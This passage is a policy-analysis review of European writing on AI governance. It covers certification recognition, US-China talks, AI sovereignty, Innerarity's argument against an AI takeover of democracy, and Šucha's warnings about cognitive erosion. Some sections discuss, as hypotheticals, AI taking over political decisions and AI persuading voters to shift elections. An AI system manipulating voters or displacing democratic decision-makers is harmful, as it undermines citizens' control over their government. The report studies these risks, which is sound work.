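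4. Spain accepts the certificate, and the hospital buys the software without a second round of tests.
5. If the software misses tumours in Spain, the Spanish regulator suspends it and the Canadian regulator shares the test records.

Recognising another country's AI certifications carries risks. Software that works on Canadian patients may do worse on Spanish patients or with different scanners, and the company may update it after certification. Developers may look for the most lenient certifier. Spain can take the product off its own market but can't make the Canadian regulator investigate. For many other high-risk systems, the AI Act lets developers assess themselves, so a partner would be recognising only the company's own assessment. The EU would also struggle to agree on a shared standard while most of its own harmonised standards remain unfinished.

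The big advantage of mutual recognition over a global treaty is that only the participating states need to agree. Ten states recognising one another in pairs would need 45 agreements, but under a shared standard each state would have to qualify only once. The Shanghai treaty admitted 29 founding members with very different laws, whereas mutual recognition requires more of its members. It also covers less, since it can't apply to military AI or systems that states build for their own use.

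Recognition would also leave many countries out. If comprehensive AI laws are as rare as Cullen International found, the first coalition would be small, and states without a capable regulator would have nothing to offer it. Cantero Gamito objects to the exclusion of the Global South, yet her plan includes no help for such states. She admits that recognition needs trust and transparency, which are both scarce.

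### A European foresight network

Her other remedy, which needs no foreign partner, is a European network for AI foresight and risk. In it, academics, civil society groups and technical experts would warn of slow-moving dangers and openly evaluate powerful models. The network would be publicly funded but independent of the institutions it advised. It would add to the model evaluations that the Commission's AI Office already does, without repeating them.

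The EU's institutions and member states would have to agree on funding and a mandate. In practice, AI companies would have to agree too, because outsiders can test a released product but need permission to examine an unreleased model or its training data. Unless the law compels access, the companies could block the most useful part of the work. The network could also lose its independence less visibly, if its funders cut its budget after an unwelcome report or if most of its experts had ties to the companies.

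Cantero Gamito's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which doesn't fit very well. Governments belong to that panel and approve its summaries line by line, and its scientists assess published research rather than run their own experiments. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which delivered its first report in 2026, is the closer equivalent. A European network would be more useful as a testing body. Unlike a treaty, it could begin with a budget decision in Europe, but it could only inform governments, not bind them.

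### Washington and Beijing

The most important talks of 2026 were between the US and China, without the EU. The two governments had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their delegations were badly matched. The US sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They tried again in September 2026. Before the talks, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described them as the first devoted only to AI since President Donald Trump's return to office. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed them within the countries' trade consultations.

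Later that month, during Xi's visit to the United States, the two countries announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to both Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, while ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government as still using "AI".

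Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he applied this first to "any military decisions" and then to major military operations, a narrower scope that would exclude many smaller strikes. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The same week, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

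Cantero Gamito's warning about agreement without commitments applies well to the military understanding. The incident channel is more concrete, since officials could use it in an emergency even if they agreed on nothing else. Flocking explains neither, because two rivals bargained directly over risks they both face, and she thinks AI policy mostly lacks such deliberate coordination. The talks better fit an argument she takes from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that informal understandings between leading states, AI labs and experts may matter more than treaties.

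They also make it harder for the EU to act as a bridge between the US and China, the role she wants for it. Larouche argues in *The geopolitics of AI governance are in flux* that US federal policy is moving closer to China's approach, which puts the state's objectives first. If so, the EU's position is becoming more distinctive, but Washington and Beijing have less need of a mediator.

### A Spanish repost

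In October 2025, two months after brief 2025/13 came out, Carlos Ferreyros Soto, who has a law doctorate from Montpellier, posted its full English text on a Spanish-language law blog with a Spanish summary, as its open licence allows. He added no criticism, but invited companies and public bodies that need advice or audits on European standards to contact him. His summary changes one of the brief's arguments by describing a tension between unilateralism and multilateralism, whereas the main text contrasts multilateralism with multistakeholder governance. Someone who read only the Spanish would miss much of Cantero Gamito's case against letting companies help make the rules.

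## AI sovereignty and democratic control

A European government that wants to govern AI must usually govern technology it has bought from abroad. Chatham House recounts that President Emmanuel Macron called AI a question of sovereignty at the 2025 Paris summit and later said there is "no such thing as happy vassalage". In *Unpacking AI sovereignty* (STG brief 2025/18), Bosoer and Innerarity (2025) ask what governments are claiming when they talk like this. The answer is unclear partly because people disagree about what both "sovereignty" and "AI" mean.

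In technology policy, sovereignty can belong to a state or to a society. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the American think tank Brookings and the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes China's version as state control over information and the exclusion of foreign competitors. In Europe the word also covers the choices open to society as a whole. The two can conflict. For example, making everyone use a state-owned chatbot would shift control from citizens to the state.

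"AI" is just as loose, since it can refer to chips, data centres, models or finished applications, and a country may control one of these and import the rest. Mügge (2024), in *EU AI sovereignty*, adds that the EU's use of "AI sovereignty" leaves unclear whether the aim is to strengthen the EU against other AI powers or citizens against large technology companies. A subsidy for a European AI giant would help against foreign powers but might do nothing for citizens.

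Bosoer and Innerarity have three main concerns. States can control less than they suggest, authoritarian governments can misuse the idea, and companies use talk of sovereign AI for strategic purposes. They recommend that policymakers:

- clarify the scope and goals of any claim to AI sovereignty
- treat AI as a social and technical system, rather than only a technology
- concentrate on areas where they have a comparative advantage
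- strengthen the Global South's representation in AI governance
- guard against "sovereignty washing", which presents a product or policy as a gain in sovereignty when dependence remains

The advice on comparative advantage is sensible but incomplete, because what a country does best may not be what it most needs to protect. A country with excellent linguists and no chip industry should probably build language data, but its hospitals may still depend on foreign cloud services. The advice is even harder to follow in poorer countries. Lawfare notes that AI sovereignty appeals to many of them as a way out of an unequal order, but warns that pursuing it could undermine the independence they want.

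### A "sovereign" cloud, layer by layer

Suppose a European health ministry wants software that summarises patients' records. An American company offers a "sovereign" cloud with a data centre inside the country. A local firm supplies a model in the national language, which it made by further training an open model from abroad.

| Layer | Who controls it | What a decision abroad could do |
|---|---|---|
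| Chips | An American designer and a Taiwanese manufacturer | Export controls could block replacements |
| Data centre and power | The cloud company's local subsidiary and the national grid | Little at first |
| Cloud software | The American parent company | Updates could stop, or a US court could order the company to cooperate |
| Patient data | The ministry, if only it holds the encryption keys | Little while the data is in storage, more when the software decrypts it for use |
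| Model | The local firm, which has its own copy | The next version of the foreign model might not be open |
| Application | The ministry and the local firm | The application would stop if the cloud did |

A cloud company can truthfully advertise that a ministry's patient data stays in the country. It is sovereignty washing when the company lets the ministry believe that nobody abroad can interrupt the service. If the company's foreign parent stopped cooperating, the ministry would still have its data and could get a copy of the model, but it might have nowhere to run the model.

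Tech Policy Press lists real products like this one, such as Amazon's "European Sovereign Cloud" and Microsoft and Google services whose sovereign features include encryption and local data storage. Those features protect against some forms of spying but do little to keep a service running.

A ministry with its own copy of a model can move it to another host, which it can't do with a model that it reaches only through an American company's servers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) therefore goes too far in calling sovereignty over models "symbolic" if the chips and other foundations remain foreign. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes a stronger arrangement, a British model called Lumen Sovereign running in a UK data centre with no outside connection. Its users don't depend on an American AI company's policies, and although the chips may well be foreign, nobody can easily switch them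 off from abroad.

Research on the marketing of sovereign AI supports Bosoer and Innerarity's third concern. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds that companies are selling sovereign data centres, clouds and language models to governments, and warns that sellers may define sovereignty on their own terms. *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, a study of news articles containing the phrase "sovereign AI", concludes that the language presents reliance on American infrastructure as empowerment. News articles are good evidence of how people talk about these products, but contracts would better show whether buyers are deceived.

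### Managing dependence

Tanner and colleagues, including Andrea Renda, whom STG lists as a part-time professor, reach a similar view of state control. They find that control of every layer is "structurally infeasible for almost any country" and recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would map its dependencies layer by layer, choose the ones it can realistically reduce, find more suppliers and partners, and use standards and purchasing rules to make switching easier. The health ministry's contract, for example, might require the cloud company to help move the software to a rival within 90 days.

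Tanner and colleagues give governments more of a procedure than Bosoer and Innerarity do. They also put more weight on the risks of protectionism, fragmented markets and public money wasted on systems that nobody uses, while Bosoer and Innerarity worry about companies exploiting the word "sovereignty".

Their funders have an interest in that question. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC donate to Brookings, and all except TSMC also support CEPS, directly or through a subsidiary. The report discloses this and says no donation influenced its findings. The finding about full independence is still persuasive, as the health ministry's case suggests. The warnings about wasted investment deserve more scrutiny, because a government that heeds them will probably keep buying from the donors.

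The report may also overrate Europe. It rates EU states as leaders in every layer except computing hardware. That includes models, although the United States has a wide lead in very large ones.

The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package of 2026 would write some of these ideas into law. Its Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June, contains a four-tier sovereignty framework for public bodies buying cloud services, according to Thoughtworks. Tiers are better than a single "sovereign" label because a tax office and a school library need different levels of protection. They also make buyers state their goals, as Bosoer and Innerarity recommend. But if a supplier could reach a high tier mainly by storing data in Europe, the law would officially endorse sovereignty washing. Suppliers would find it much harder to mislead buyers if the tiers also tested who can stop the service.

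Like EuroStack and the AI Continent Action Plan before it, the package concentrates on infrastructure. But a country could own all of its AI infrastructure and still let software make decisions that belong to voters.

### Innerarity's impossibility argument

Members of the Chair's team had taken up that problem three years before the sovereignty brief. In *Neither fish nor fowl* (brief 2022/30), Bosoer, Cantero Gamito and colleagues (2022) ask whether AI might solve political problems with less bias than people. They think it unwise to reject AI's solutions immediately, but they argue that politics means deciding amid ambiguity and contingency, which linear reasoning can't do. They conclude that AI should be democratised. That conclusion would hold even if AI could make such decisions, because an AI that was excellent at politics would need democratic control at least as much as a poor one.

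Innerarity developed the premise in a journal article, which he submitted in July 2022. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Algorithms can solve only predetermined problems that mathematics can express. They can't judge what is relevant in an unforeseen situation or question whether a goal makes sense.
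2. Strictly political decisions are the ones that remain unclear after all the evidence and expert advice is in, often because people dispute the goals.
3. People are good at such decisions, because they understand context and can judge from little information.
4. The limit on algorithms comes from the nature of the technology, "whatever its evolutionary state", so better data and more computing power won't remove it.

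Innerarity concludes that AI can't take over political decisions without "regrettable losses", a weaker claim than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that a takeover "could happen factually", but says it would be an inappropriate substitution that led to bad decisions. The takeover he calls impossible is one that happens because AI is better at politics.

The first premise fits older software better than today's more capable AI. Innerarity describes "if… then" decision trees and a logic of zeros and ones that can't handle ambiguity. Language models can respond to a vague request with a clarifying question or point out that a question rests on a bad assumption. He contrasts a child who recognises a cat after seeing two pictures with a machine that needs a huge number, but current models can often learn a new category from a few examples. Binary hardware also doesn't imply binary reasoning,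 since people can reason about matters of degree even though a neuron either fires or doesn't.

The fourth premise is therefore doubtful too. To show that no future system could do politics well, Innerarity would need an argument that covers every kind of AI. His main candidate is the frame problem, a puzzle from 1969 about how a program can tell which facts matter in a given situation. AI systems still miss relevant facts, but they have become much better at finding them, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

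The second premise is much stronger. Suppose a town can afford either a flood wall or a hospital wing. AI might forecast the lives each would save, but residents could still disagree about whether to favour the people by the river or the sick, and more computing power would not settle that. Yet if there is no correct answer, it is hard to see how people could be better than AI at finding it, so the reason to leave the choice to residents is that they have a right to make it.

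Innerarity also makes this argument, more briefly. He writes that even if algorithms could run the whole process, democratic decisions would owe their legitimacy to popular authorisation rather than to their quality. This is his best argument, because it would still hold however much AI improved. It is also a claim about who ought to decide, although he presents his thesis as mainly about what AI can know.

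He has kept his original position. In a later UOC interview, *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he says machines lack common sense and people must spell everything out for them. His example is a Dutch benefits system that treated mistakes by migrants with poor Dutch as fraud. A current language model would probably notice the poor Dutch. The case better supports his concession, since a government handed decisions to a system that was bad at them.

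### Losing control without a better machine

*Is artificial intelligence threatening democracy?* (Galariotis, 2024, brief 2024/06), the school's next brief on the subject, summarises a policy dialogue that the Chair held in Florence in May 2023. Galariotis, who had also co-written the 2022 brief, argues that AI may optimise for a false picture of reality, and that even complete data would not let models capture the subjective side of politics. He calls leaving democratic politics to AI "a significant gamble". Most of the invited scholars and policymakers thought AI could become a useful tool for democracy, but the brief doesn't test that belief.

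Governments might take the gamble of delegating decisions to AI. Officials can do so because it is cheap or fast, or because it gives them something to blame, without believing that AI governs better. Innerarity (2025) writes in *Governance of Algorithms* that a need to automate collective decisions "naturally arises" once a community becomes complex enough, and in the UOC interview he calls the growing use of algorithms in decision-making "unstoppable". His impossibility argument does not show that governments will refuse to delegate, because it concerns only how good the decisions would be.

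An AI could also shape a government by persuading enough people to change their votes, even if every election went ahead as normal. It would need to be good at persuasion, but not at weighing public goals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report for UNESCO, Innerarity (2024) warns that campaigns can use AI to profile voters and sway them individually. In *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, Giovanola (2026) lists "hypersuasion" among the risks to democracy, along with cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a tool.

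*The Rise of the Sophocrats* (Calloni, 2026) describes an emerging form of rule based on control of the infrastructure through which people come to know things. A few companies could have that control.

### Šucha's warning about human abilities

Šucha (2025) gives the school's most urgent warning on a subject close to cognitive offloading. In *Preserving human agency in the age of AI* (brief 2025/12), he argues that AI is eroding essential human capabilities and threatening social cohesion. He says governments have three to five years from July 2025 to act, after which AI may be capable enough to permanently alter people's relationship with technology. His main remedy is "psycho-emotional resilience", supported by skills training and stronger communities.

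Šucha set out his evidence more fully the next year, first in a talk with almost the same title, *Preserving Human Agency in the Age of AI* (Šucha, 2026). In his slides, he states that "Cognitive Atrophy Is Real" and cites a 2025 MIT Media Lab study that associated regular ChatGPT use with weaker memory and critical thinking. He also cites research on satellite navigation and media multitasking.

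A week later, Šucha published a much more careful journal paper, *The silent accumulation* (2026), in which he separates documented findings from plausible mechanisms and from speculation. The findings on attention are mostly correlations with small to moderate effects. Large studies find small associations between technology use and teenagers' wellbeing. He considers the evidence on dependence in decision-making the strongest, including studies that link satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. Much of this research concerns phones, social media and navigation rather than current AI, and he admits that extending it to AI needs further validation.

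The central claim, that many harmless-looking systems do serious damage together, remains a hypothesis. Šucha compares them to pollutants and describes three ways their effects could combine. Suppose each of five apps would lower a person's attention score by one point. If the effects add up, the person loses five points. If the apps reinforce one another, the loss might be eight. If there is a threshold, nothing happens until the fourth or fifth app, and then the score drops suddenly. Assessments under the AI Act cover systems individually, so they could miss all three patterns.

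He proposes three remedies:

- Developers would assess how their product adds to the AI that people already use.
- Governments would track attention, emotional control and independent decision-making through existing surveys, such as the PISA school tests.
- Economists would put a value on these abilities, as they have for ecosystems.

The monitoring is the best of these, because it would test the theory before anyone used it to regulate. Šucha says that if the first three years reveal no significant associations, the case for intensive governance weakens. The economic valuation looks much weaker, because he suggests these abilities are worth "several percentage points of global GDP" but shows no calculation.

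This programme is hard to reconcile with the brief's deadline. Under the paper's timetable, baseline monitoring takes until the end of year three, and the new measures enter regular surveys between years three and five. Governments would get their first solid results at about the time the brief expects the window to close. They could take simple precautions before then, such as keeping some schoolwork free of AI.

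### Where Šucha and Innerarity disagree

Innerarity's third premise depends on people staying good at political judgement. He writes that humans can use data technologies "without having to sacrifice our special ability" to make decisions when data is scarce. Šucha thinks people lose such abilities when they stop using them. If Šucha is right, Innerarity's argument gets weaker every year that officials rely on AI, even if AI never improves.

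Innerarity and Šucha also expect different kinds of failure. Innerarity expects AI to make bad political decisions, which voters might notice and reject. In an essay for Social Europe, Šucha argues that the greatest danger comes from what AI does well. He cites a British trial in which an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. A ministry that saves this much time is tempted to cut junior posts, where people learn judgement. Its reports look as good as before, but when the system makes a mistake, nobody left can recognise it.

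The essay offers a mechanism and some expert intuition, but no example of a ministry where this has happened. It proposes testing for it with a "dependency index" that would regularly compare how officials perform with and without AI. If their unaided work held steady over several years of heavy AI use, Innerarity's confidence would look justified, while a steady decline would support Šucha.

Innerarity told UOC that the public suffers from "digital hysteria" and called his latest book "a sedative", while Šucha calls for urgent action. A government could still follow both by reserving certain decisions for people, as Innerarity's view of politics requires, and making sure those people practise enough to decide well.

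### UNESCO and other readers

UNESCO commissioned Innerarity's 2024 report, the clearest sign that the Chair's work on democracy has reached an international body. The report cites both brief 2022/30 and the impossibility article. Innerarity is citing his own work, however, and two of his co-authors on the brief, Bosoer and Cantero Gamito, commented on the text, so the citations are not evidence of independent support for his ideas. UNESCO also states that the report's opinions are not necessarily its own.

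The report turns the philosophy into advice for UNESCO's member states, recommending labels on AI-generated content, audits of algorithms, and the treatment of data as a public good. Innerarity also wants independent oversight before harm occurs, because large companies can usually pay fines quickly and some damage can't be undone. He repeats that algorithms can help reach goals but should not set them. Here he bases that argument mainly on democratic legitimacy, which makes it stronger than it was in the article.

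Innerarity's book *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* won the Eugenio Trías Essay Prize, according to UOC. Urteaga's review, *Reseña de Innerarity, D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, appeared in a journal in January 2026. Urteaga, like Innerarity, works in the Basque Country's university system.

In March 2026 Šucha spoke to a more practical audience, a skills network of the European Training Foundation, which is an EU agency. He told the network that retraining programmes may assume mental abilities that AI is eroding. His profile in Social Europe says he used to head the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which gives him good access to such audiences. He also founded ResilientCore, a platform about human agency and AI, and its web address appears on the slide recommending mental resilience. His journal paper declares no commercial or financial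 conflict of interest, but officials considering resilience training should get a second opinion on whether it works.
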